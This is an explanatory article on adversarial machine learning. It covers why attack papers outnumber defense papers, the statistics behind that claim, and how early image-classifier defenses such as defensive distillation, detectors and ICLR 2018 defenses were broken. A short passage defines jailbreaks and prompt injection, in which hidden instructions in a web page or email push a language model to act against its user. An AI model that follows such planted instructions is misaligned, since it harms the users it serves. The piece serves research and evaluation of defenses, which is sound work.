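# Publication incentives and the cycle of attack and defense papers in adversarial machine learning

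## Attacks, defenses and how the field publishes

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks, which are methods for deliberately making machine-learning models fail, and defenses, which are methods for preventing those failures. For more than a decade, the field has repeated a cycle in which one group publishes an attack, other groups publish defenses against it, and better attacks soon defeat most of those defenses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defenses quickly turn out to be incorrect. Some of this happens because defending a model is hard. Some of it may come from how researchers publish, particularly what reviewers accept and what earns credit.

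### Adversarial examples and how researchers measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong output. Goodfellow and Papernot's *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* illustrates this with a photograph of a panda. After an attacker adds a small, carefully calculated pattern, a classifier labels the photograph a gibbon with high confidence.

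To see what "small" means, take a photograph of an airplane. A computer stores it as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Suppose the attacker may change every value by at most 8, so that a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, and the limit then becomes 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give this limit as an example of the simple rules under which the field began. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, the rule is

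$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \frac{8}{255}$$

where $i$ runs over all the values in the image. The usual name for a rule of this form is a max-norm bound.

Most attacks use the model's gradient to choose changes within the bound. The gradient measures how the model's output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The attacker adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", often repeating this step many times. The result still looks like an airplane to a person, but the model may classify it as a cat because many tiny changes have all pushed its output the same way.

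The bound is one part of a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants. In the example, the attacker may change every pixel a little and wants the model to label the image "cat". The strictest common assumption about the attacker's knowledge is the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows both the defense and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs). Security researchers like this assumption because a defense that relies on secrecy fails once attackers learn how it works.

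Two numbers summarize most experiments. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, but only 600 after an attacker alters them. Its robust accuracy is 60%. If the researchers attacked only the 950 images it originally labeled correctly, the attack success rate is 350 out of 950, or about 37%.

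Both numbers depend on how good the attack was, which causes much of the trouble in the field. Ideally, robust accuracy would measure a model's accuracy on the worst possible inputs within the bound. Nobody can try every input, so researchers report accuracy on the worst ones their attack found, and a poor attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

Occasionally, arithmetic alone shows that a reported robust accuracy is wrong. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) gives an example using images of handwritten digits, whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same gray square. With ten digits to choose from, no model can then be right more than about 10% of the time, so any higher robust accuracy reported at that bound is a mistake.

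More often the mistake is harder to see. Goodfellow and Papernot describe a thought experiment in which a defender makes the model output only the word "airplane", where it used to output "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A slight change to the image now leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient carries no information and an attack that relies on it fails. Yet every image that fooled the model before still fools it. The attacker can train a substitute model that has a useful gradient, build adversarial examples on it, and use them on the original, where they very often work. Researchers use the term "obfuscated gradients" for this kind of defect, which hides the direction an attack would follow and so makes a weak defense look strong.

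The remedy is to test a defense with an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defense with knowledge of how it works. The easier but weaker alternative is to reuse a static test set, a fixed collection of old attacks, on each new defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) already called adaptive attacks the de facto standard for evaluating defenses.

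An empirical defense is supported only by the failure of the attacks that people have tried. In adversarial training, a well-known example, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Goodfellow and Papernot found that models trained on single-step attacks, which take little computation, usually resist new attacks of the same kind but are usually fooled by attacks that use many steps and more computation. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated bound can succeed, and this holds for future attacks too if the proof is sound and the code matches it. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside the bound, however. Drawing on an earlier review of the area, Zhang (2026) notes in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that methods that give meaningful guarantees for small models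 often do not scale cleanly to larger ones. The cycle of attack and defense papers therefore mostly involves empirical defenses.

Much of the field has since moved from images to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's intent, for example by sending messages the user never asked for. Neither problem has a natural counterpart to the 8/255 bound, since the attacker may write anything. Success is also harder to score than in image classification, where a wrong label is easy to identify, because someone has to decide whether the text is harmful. Researchers now commonly use a second language model, called a judge model, for this. Rando and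 colleagues point out that many such setups count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one.

### Conferences, preprints and reviewers

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and acceptance at a leading one counts as a full publication. Researchers submit work on attacks and defenses to both machine-learning and security conferences. The large machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The leading security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

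The two families differ greatly in size. In 2025, the NeurIPS main track received 21,575 submissions, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290, about one in four (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). NDSS (2026) accepted 265 papers over the whole year.

Most authors post their work on arXiv, a free online archive without peer review, before a conference decides whether to accept it. NeurIPS (2026) allows this in its main-track handbook even though its reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. One purpose of the rule is to let authors put a public date on a result. Preprints also let attacks and defenses follow each other faster than the conference calendar would allow, because a critic can post an attack on an accepted defense before the defense has been presented. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher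 now at Anthropic and the best-known breaker of defenses, kept a list of arXiv papers on adversarial examples that held 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda trained an automatic classifier to continue the list and had added 2,806 more papers by September 1, 2026.

A few unpaid reviewers, themselves researchers, read each submission, and more senior researchers called area chairs weigh their reviews. ICLR (2026) collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people for its 2026 conference, or about four per reviewer and about four per submission. ICML now requires some authors to review in return for submitting, so not all reviewers are strictly volunteers.

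ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions have grown much faster than the pool of good reviewers. The NeurIPS chairs admit that growth makes reviewing noisier, partly because they must recruit less experienced reviewers and partly because few people are experts in new topics yet.

The NeurIPS handbook gives authors nine pages for the main text, and they may submit their code separately as supplementary material, which reviewers need not read. This exemption matters especially for defenses, because the evidence for an empirical defense is the output of its evaluation code.

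Universities and research laboratories consider conference acceptances and citation counts when they hire and promote researchers. It is hard to say how much a single attack or defense paper affects a career.

### The cycle in four steps

1. **Attack.** Researchers show that a model, or a whole class of models, fails under some threat model. They gain a publication and, if the attack is new, a long run of citations, since anyone who later proposes a defense has to test against it. Zhang argues that an attack can keep its prestige even after the specific exploit has gone out of date.

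2. **Defense.** Other researchers propose a remedy and report high robust accuracy against the attacks they tried. They too gain a publication, and they usually gain it before any outsider has seriously tested the remedy. Users gain only if the defense holds.

3. **Break.** Someone designs an adaptive attack and shows that the defense fails, as happened to several defenses accepted at ICLR in 2018. The result is often a break paper, one whose main finding is that a published defense does not work. Its writer gains credit for the catch. Everyone else learns not to rely on the defense, which normally keeps its place in the conference proceedings.

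4. **New defense.** The same group or another one repairs the flaw, cites the break as the reason for the new work, and can publish again. Then somebody has to test the repair.

Carlini's 2024 essay describes a small example of the last three steps. After IEEE S&P had accepted a defense for image classifiers, he changed one line of its evaluation code and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Its developers responded by adding a component that their paper had not described, and he broke that version by changing one line too. Their third version changed about 300 lines of code, and it failed when he disabled one of them. By then he had broken more than 30 published defenses, and he had expected to be done with such work years earlier.

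### Two complaints

People who are unhappy with this cycle tend to make one of two complaints. The first is that the field rewards attacks too much. Zhang collected 16 systematization papers, which are papers that organize and assess existing research in an area of computer security, and sorted the works they cite into attacks and defenses. After removing duplicates he had 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 to 1. The balance varied widely between conferences:

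| Conference | Attack papers per defense paper, in Zhang's count |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| CCS | 1.95 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

These figures deserve some caution because they come from the citations in 16 papers, and a few of those papers strongly affect the totals. One, on attacks against models whose internals the attacker cannot see, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defenses. Another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defenses. If most of those 162 appeared at machine-learning conferences, which seems likely, that one review accounts for a good part of the contrast in the table. Zhang's numbers are also compatible with a field that simply has more attacks worth reporting. They show an imbalance in the cited literature but don't establish that rewards cause it.

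The second complaint is that reviewers accept weak defenses too easily. Carlini gives the example of a defense paper from IEEE S&P 2024 whose results looked wrong even without running any code. The paper reported over 60% robust accuracy on handwritten digits with a permitted change of 0.5 per pixel, where the gray-square argument allows about 10%. It also reported that accuracy rose under attack, from 83% to 94%. A defense paper accepted at the same conference a year earlier reported results for a permitted change of 2.5, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Two papers cannot establish how often this happens, but Rando and colleagues also complain that evaluations without rigor have held the field back for a decade.

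Zhang thinks the field holds defenses to a standard that few can meet, while Carlini has seen defenses pass review with mathematically impossible results. Both could be right if reviewers ask for many experiments but check few of them. But if a conference responded to Carlini only by reviewing defenses more strictly, it would probably accept fewer of them and worsen the imbalance Zhang describes.

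## Why an attack is easier to publish than a defense

Researchers can show that a model is vulnerable with one attack that works, but to show that a defense protects it, they must rule out every permitted attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A successful attack is also easier to check, because the attacker can share the altered image and anyone can run the model on it, while a defender has nothing comparable to share without a proof.

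Suppose 12 people each try a different idea for breaking a defense, and the defense has a 90% chance of surviving each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it survives all of them is

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

If a defense has a 90% chance of surviving each of 12 independent attacks, it has about a 28% chance of surviving all of them. To have a 90% chance of surviving all 12, it would need about a 99.1% chance against each. Real attack ideas overlap, so a defense that has survived one is probably more likely to survive the next, and its chance of surviving all 12 would then be higher than 28%. But people can try more than 12 attacks once a defense is public.

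The same numbers strongly favor a researcher who writes attack papers. If each idea has a 10% chance of working, a researcher who tries 12 has a 72% chance of at least one success and can leave the failures out of the paper.

### Why defending is technically hard

Goodfellow and Papernot gave two technical reasons in 2017 why attackers had the easier job. One is that finding an adversarial example means solving an optimization problem. Let $f$ be the model, $y$ the correct label of image $x$, and $L$ a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. With the usual limit on changes, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

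$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \frac{8}{255}$$

For a neural network this problem is non-convex. Roughly, the landscape of possible changes has many peaks, and a search that climbs one may never find the highest. This doesn't stop an attacker, who only needs a peak high enough to change the label, but a defender has to show that even the highest peak is too low to do so. Researchers had no good theoretical tools for describing the solutions to such problems.

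The other reason is that a defended model has to give good outputs for every possible input, although it normally receives very few. A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 values. If an attacker may change each by up to 8 in either direction, each has up to 17 possible settings, so a single image has about $10^{3780}$ possible versions.

Attackers don't have the advantage everywhere. In cryptography, given reasonable assumptions such as a correct implementation, people can send messages that an attacker cannot decrypt. Differential privacy adds randomness to an algorithm so that it reveals little about any one person's data, and this guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows or later invents. Goodfellow and Papernot did not know whether defenders would ever gain such an advantage against adversarial examples or whether that was impossible in theory.

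### The case that rewards favor attacks

Zhang argues in his position paper that the field produces too little defense research, partly because of what it rewards. The difficulty of building defenses would explain a shortage of ones that work, but it explains a shortage of defense papers less well, since researchers could still publish partial remedies and careful reports of failure.

To count the attack and defense papers cited in 16 reviews, he labeled each work by its main contribution, going by its title and what the citing paper said about it, and by the abstract if he was still unsure. He excluded surveys, benchmarks and works that were not mainly about attack or defense. The overall ratio of attack to defense papers was 1.24 to 1, but it varied by field. Security venues had 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers, or 2.10 to 1, while AI venues had 332 and 297, or 1.12 to 1. Among the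 AI venues, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all had ratios slightly below 1, while the computer vision conferences CVPR, ICCV and ECCV had 4.64, 10 and 17 attack papers per defense paper.

Zhang also counted attack and defense papers in another group of surveys. In the 15 for which he calculated a ratio, the average was 2.15 attacks per defense.

An attack is easier to publish than a defense partly because novelty can be enough for an attack. Researchers can publish one if they find a new weakness, apply a known technique to a new target, or test a system under a threat model that nobody had tried. Every newly released language model therefore gives them another target. A new defense still has to survive adaptive attacks before reviewers will accept it as a contribution.

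Reviewers also expect a defense to work across many models and datasets without much loss of speed or accuracy, whereas an attack may only have to work on one version of one model. Zhang adds that defenses can interfere with each other. He cites a review by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, which showed that a method that improves robustness may weaken privacy or another kind of security. A careful author would have to test for these side effects too.

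Zhang thinks durability and cost make attacks even easier to publish than defenses. Researchers tend to treat a new vulnerability as a lasting insight into how models behave, and a defense as a temporary repair. A defense can also be much more expensive than the attack. Horváth and colleagues, whom Zhang cites, found that people can extract a neural network from a chip by measuring it physically with fairly accessible laboratory equipment. Preventing this may require redesigning the hardware, which a university group is badly placed to do.

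Companies have reasons to keep their protections secret, which would make defenses look scarce in the published literature even if companies used many of them. The small number of published defenses is a cause for concern, but it may understate how many are in use.

The case that attacks are easier to publish than defenses rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers hold defenses to a higher standard because so many published ones have failed. On this account, reviewers suspect gaps in a defense's evaluation even when they have no evidence of any. Researchers rarely have time to run enough extra experiments before the decision, so the reviewers reject the paper. This leaves researchers with little motivation to improve defenses.

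This is a plausible account from people who work on the problem, but they give no figures on rejections.

### How far to trust the count

The two reviews with the largest effects on Zhang's main ratio shift it in opposite directions. One is an SoK ("systematization of knowledge") paper by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) on black-box attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model. The other, by Li, Xie and Li, covers certified robustness. The table shows the total without these two reviews.

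| Papers counted | Attacks | Defenses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 reviews, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 reviews, duplicates included | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| The same, without the black-box review | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| The same, without the certified-robustness review | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| The same, without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Attacks outnumber defenses in every row, and 12 of the 16 reviews cite more attacks than defenses (Zhang's text gives 11, but his table shows 12). The median review cites about 1.8 attacks per defense, so the lean toward attacks is not due to one extreme bibliography.

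The ratio of attacks to defenses may still reflect the subjects chosen for literature reviews. As Zhang notes, the most attack-heavy reviews each cover one class of attack, and the defense-heavy ones tend to cover a defensive method. Judging by their titles, four of the 16 reviews cover both attacks and defenses more broadly. Together those four cite 196 attacks and 176 defenses, a ratio of 1.11 to 1.

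The black-box review probably also explains much of the contrast between vision conferences and the rest of AI. For that review, Suya and colleagues specifically searched CVPR, ICCV and ECCV for attacks on image classifiers, and nearly all the papers Zhang counted in their bibliography were attacks.

Some labels are also open to dispute. Zhang classifies tools that help people avoid facial recognition as attacks, because they defeat a machine-learning system. Someone trying not to be tracked might call them defenses. Swapping the labels in that one review would lower the ratio with duplicates from 1.40 to 1.26.

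Zhang's average of 2.15 attacks per defense across surveys is skewed upward because it averages ratios. If one survey cites four attacks per defense and another cites four defenses per attack, the average is 2.125, even though the two surveys balance each other. Zhang's average also leaves out a survey with 14 attacks and 68 defenses. His text mentions 21 surveys, but his table lists 24, with a total of 878 attacks and 557 defenses, or 1.58 attacks per defense.

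An independent count gives firmer support for an imbalance at security conferences. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the proceedings of the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. It found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defenses against such attacks, and 72% of them focused on attacks, or about 2.6 attack papers per defense paper. The survey counted papers the conferences published, not papers later reviews cited, so the choice of review topics cannot explain the result.

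Neither count includes rejected papers, so they cannot show whether reviewers prefer attacks. A conference that publishes 60 attack papers and 25 defenses, for example, may have received 240 attacks and 100 defenses and accepted a quarter of each, which would show no preference. Or it may have received 150 of each and accepted 40% of the attacks but only 17% of the defenses. Reviewers could correct their standard if it is unfair, but a shortage of defense submissions would need a different remedy.

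ICLR's reviews and decisions are public, and *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and Heo, 2025) used them to study more than 28,000 submissions from 2017 to 2025. It found that clearer writing, earlier submission and effective resolution of disagreements between reviewers were associated with higher chances of acceptance. Nobody seems to have used these data to publish separate acceptance rates for attacks and defenses, although Zhang's labeling method would be good enough for a first attempt. The results might not hold for security conferences, where attacks clearly outnumber defenses, because Zhang found almost equal numbers of each at ICLR.

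### Tests that flatter attacks

Zhang also charges that researchers routinely evaluate attacks under favorable conditions, which makes threats look worse than they are. The evidence for this is better than the evidence about acceptance, though it comes from several different problems.

Some tests don't measure the attack they are meant to evaluate. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A fair test compares texts that the developer randomly included with texts that the developer randomly left out. Outsiders seldom have these for a large language model, so many researchers sorted texts by date instead. They treated Wikipedia passages from before the training data's cutoff date as likely members, and passages about later events as non-members.

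Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a simple classifier to separate members from non-members by counting words, without using the language model. They measured its AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. On WikiMIA, a widely used dataset, the word counter reached 0.99, while the attack published with the dataset had reached 0.74. The most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023.

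Meeus and colleagues found that neither the older attacks nor five recent ones did significantly better than guessing on randomly split data. By then researchers had tested at least 10 new attacks on datasets split by date. The two papers that began this practice had appeared at ICLR and USENIX Security, and Meeus led one of them.

Attacks are usually easy to check, but there are exceptions. An altered image that fools a model is enough to show that the attack works, whereas a claim that a record was in the training data is statistical, and its reliability depends on the test data. Carlini's complaint about reviewers who accept impossible results from defenders seems to apply to some attacks too.

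Suya and colleagues found a subtler problem in the 164 black-box attacks they surveyed. Some comparisons gave the new attack resources that the old one lacked. For example, Tashiro and colleagues proposed an attack guided by substitute models, which the attacker can inspect. It needed 1,242 queries to the target model on average, while an older method called Square Attack needed 2,317 without substitutes. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same substitutes. They first tried adversarial examples built on the substitutes, and ran Square Attack only on the images where those failed. This simple combination needed 117 queries on average and succeeded every time, while the newer attack succeeded 97.7% of the time.

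They also found many evaluations in easy settings, where success rates are so high that it is hard to tell which attack is better. Zhang cites their review as evidence of leniency toward attacks, and much of it supports that reading, but weak testing also made some attacks look weaker than they were. Researchers usually stopped attacks after a fixed number of steps, and one method's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when Suya and colleagues let it run longer.

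A third problem is realism. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems. To see what real attackers do, they looked at a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that people use to steal passwords. In July 2022 it flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers inspected about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples. The people behind those pages had mostly used simple tricks such as blurring a logo, cropping it or changing the style of the company's name. The researchers found no sign that anyone needed to compute a gradient, though they could not rule out that someone had.

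Even a sensible measure of an attacker's effort can mislead. The same researchers studied a contest in which teams had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors. The winning pair used 320 queries and the third-placed entrant used 608, so the winners' attack took less effort by the usual measure, the number of queries. But the winners took 42 days, while the third-placed entrant, working alone, took 12.

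Eykholt and colleagues give an example of generous assumptions from a USENIX Security 2023 paper about hospital staff who want to hide improper access to patient records. The paper assumed that a nurse or doctor knew the internals of the model that looks for suspicious access. It also tested a version in which the attacker knew only part of the week's access log. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that this part still contained 24,749 records, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe about 140.

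If a paper assumes that the attacker knows everything and can query the model without limit, attacks become easier to demonstrate and defenses harder. These assumptions don't make an attack paper wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, even if companies sensibly deal with common threats first.

Eykholt and colleagues measured how much unlimited queries help an attacker. They ran Square Attack 100 times on an adversarially trained image classifier, and it succeeded every time. When they added a monitor that flagged users who sent very similar images in succession, the attack succeeded in 13 of 100 trials. An attacker can evade such a monitor by mixing in enough unrelated images, which takes time and perhaps money. A defense that only slows attackers or makes them spend more may be worth having in practice, but a researcher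 would struggle to publish it if reviewers ask whether a fully informed attacker could get around it.

### Whether attacks have to come first

Zhang takes seriously the objection that the field may need an attack-heavy literature at its current stage. People cannot protect a system sensibly before they know how it fails, and a defense based on a poor understanding of the threats could be weak or misleading. Attack research can also show that people have overestimated a threat. Zhang's example is a review by Du and colleagues of gradient inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct private data from the updates that participants exchange while training a shared model. Du and colleagues found that some of these attacks were weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

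Zhang replies that this argument no longer fits areas such as adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers), where researchers have spent years mapping the threats and one more attack may be worth less than a better defense. He also argues that if the imbalance belonged to an early stage, it should have shrunk as the field matured. Instead, attacks overtook defenses around 2016 and the gap widened from 2017 to 2022, with its peak in 2021. It narrowed afterwards, but Zhang attributes this to the time it takes for new papers to be cited in reviews.

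The reply about timing is weaker than it looks, because the gap he describes is the number of attack papers minus the number of defense papers. If a field grows from 10 attacks and 8 defenses a year to 100 and 80, the gap grows from 2 to 20 while the ratio stays the same. New technology can also restart the mapping, as happened when researchers turned to language models. His point about well-studied areas still holds, and he concludes that some areas still need mostly attack research while others now need more good defenses.

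Zhang also considers the objection that the field has enough ideas for defenses and too few people turning them into products. Many proposed defenses slow a system down, cost too much or require new hardware, and more papers would not change that. He accepts much of this and widens his appeal to include engineering, maintenance and secure hardware. But he thinks public research still matters, because outsiders cannot examine or build on a defense that exists only inside a company. He does not settle which incentives would produce more public research.

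## The first defenses and how they were broken, 2013 to 2018

In the early years, attacks came first. In 2013, groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy each showed that a slight change to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. Biggio's group also distinguished attackers by how much they knew about the system, and later researchers did the same.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the problem they solved as

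$$\min_{x'} \; c\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + \text{loss}_t(x')$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $t$ the label the attacker wants. The loss is small when the model outputs $t$, and $c$ sets how heavily the search penalizes large changes. The attacker has to repeat the search with several values of $c$ for every image, which is slow.

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues published a much faster method, the fast gradient sign attack. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$:

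$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla \text{loss}_t(x))$$

Szegedy's group had thought of adversarial examples as blind spots in a highly non-linear network. Along with the attack, Goodfellow's group offered a new explanation, arguing that networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Suppose a score adds up 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that increases the score adds only about 0.0003 per pixel but about 0.96 in total.

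The fast attack was a poor test of a defense, however, because it often failed even against undefended networks. When Carlini and Wagner later ran it on such networks with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, it succeeded on 42% of handwritten digits and 51% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. A version that took many small steps succeeded on all of them.

### Defensive distillation

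The best-known early defense came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It changes how a network turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. If $Z_i$ is the logit for label $i$, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. With two labels and logits of 5 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. A temperature of 100 gives about 51% and 49%.

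The developer trains a first network at a high temperature and uses it to relabel the training images with probabilities, such as "80% a seven, 20% a one". The developer then trains a second network of the same size on these softer labels, at the same temperature, and runs it at temperature 1 to classify new images. The softer labels were meant to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely and so remove the blind spots.

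The results looked excellent. On one network the defense cut the attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%, and Papernot and colleagues reported that it shrank the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$. On handwritten digits the success rate fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100, and a trend like this normally makes a result more convincing.

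Eight months later, in July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that distillation had stopped the old attack by inflating the logits, without making the network more secure. During training the network divides its logits by 100, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger. By one measure, their average size rose from 5.8 to 482. When the developer sets the temperature back to 1, a gap of 5 between two logits becomes a gap of 500. The less likely label gets a probability of about $10^{-217}$, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so it gives an attack no direction to follow. This is very close to the thought experiment in which a model outputs only the word "airplane". An attack that used the logits directly still had a gradient, but it failed because it gave equal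 weight to every change in a logit, even one that barely affected the output. The inflated logits made this flaw worse.

The attacker can undo the inflation by dividing the logits by 100 again and computing the gradient of the resulting probabilities. With this change and two smaller ones, the old attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled network, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average, and on 86% of images against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner noted that the comparison was not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it showed no benefit from distillation.

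They followed this in August with a more general attack that works on the logits directly. It replaces the loss with

$$\ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\right)$$

This number stays positive while any other label outranks the target and reaches zero when the target catches up. Its calculation skips the step that distillation flattens. The attack found an adversarial example for every image tested on distilled networks. The attacker did need a bigger change on CIFAR-10, where the average distance between the original and altered image rose from 0.33 to 0.60. But a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by about 1% of its range, which is hard to see.

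The fast gradient attack still failed on distilled networks after Carlini and Wagner had corrected the logits, and they wrote that they could not explain why. A researcher who had made only that correction and tried only that attack would have concluded that distillation worked.

Researchers continued to study distillation after it was broken. Papernot and colleagues extended the method to deal with numerical instabilities. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classed distillation as an example of gradient masking, an older and broader term for hiding gradients, but described it separately because it was so popular.

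### Ten detectors

Since nobody could reliably classify adversarial examples, several groups tried to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers of the previous year. Three used a second neural network to recognize altered images. Three used principal component analysis, which describes data by its main directions of variation, and two used other statistical tests. The last two used blurring or randomization.

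Some of the original papers had tested their detectors only on weak attacks, such as the fast gradient attack. Carlini and Wagner first tried a stronger attack by someone who did not know about the detector. Six of the ten detectors did much worse against it than their developers had believed. An attacker who knew the detector and its weights beat all ten. Against this attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

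An attacker who did not know the weights, only how the developer had trained the detector, could still succeed by using a substitute model.

A detector by Gong and colleagues shows how differently a defense can perform against unaware and informed attackers. The detector is a separate network trained to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, it identified 98% of new adversarial examples from an attacker unaware of it, even though they were made with the stronger attack.

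To attack it knowingly, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one model with an eleventh label, "adversarial". If $D(x)$ is the detector's output, positive for suspicious images, the score of the extra label is

$$(D(x)+1)\cdot \max_i Z_i(x)$$

If the classifier's highest logit is 10, a detector output of 0.5 gives the extra label a score of 15, so the merged model outputs "adversarial". A detector output of −0.2 gives the extra label a score of 8, so the merged model outputs the classifier's own label. The attacker can run the usual attack on the merged model with a target label such as "3". Any image that gets this label has fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The attack succeeded every time, and the average distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it.

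Grosse and colleagues proposed a related defense that retrained the classifier itself with an eleventh label for adversarial images. It detected 98.5% of the images made by an attacker unaware of the defense, but it also failed every time against an attacker who knew about it.

Neither paper had claimed that its detector worked on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, the detectors could catch 70% of adversarial examples only if they also flagged 40% of ordinary images.

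The merged score needed careful design, because a badly scaled formula makes adversarial examples very hard to find. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious formula often made a detector look much stronger than it was. Researchers who try one adaptive attack on their own defense and see it fail have an incentive to stop there, because they can already write the paper and would have no defense to publish if they found an attack that worked.

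### Nine defenses at ICLR 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) published the best-known break of the period in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They counted 13 defense papers at ICLR 2018, of which 9 claimed white-box security without a proof. They broke 6 of those 9 completely and 1 partly. All 7 relied on obfuscated gradients, which came in three kinds.

**Shattered gradients** arise when a defense includes a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 105 and 106 both become 96, so a slight change has no effect and the gradient is zero.

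The remedy is to replace the awkward step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The attacker runs the image through the real defense, rounding included, and then works backward as if the rounding had done nothing. If $r$ is the rounding step and $h$ the classifier behind it, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x\, h(r(x)) \approx \nabla_z\, h(z)\,\big|_{z=r(x)}$$

An attacker can approximate the gradient by treating the rounding step as if it left the image unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation. The resulting gradient is inexact but usually points in a useful direction, because a rounded image looks much like the original. If the gradient indicates that a higher pixel value would help the attack, the attacker can raise the pixel from 105 to 113. The defense rounds 105 to 96 but 113 to 128, so a change of 8 in the image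 becomes a change of 32 in the classifier's input. The method also defeats JPEG compression, whose output similarly resembles its input.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that make random choices for each image. A gradient computed for one choice may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many. Xie and colleagues' defense resized each image randomly and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. They had dismissed an attack over more of these choices as computationally impossible, but there are only 12,528 combinations of size and position, and the attacker needs only a sample of them. Averaging reduced the model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

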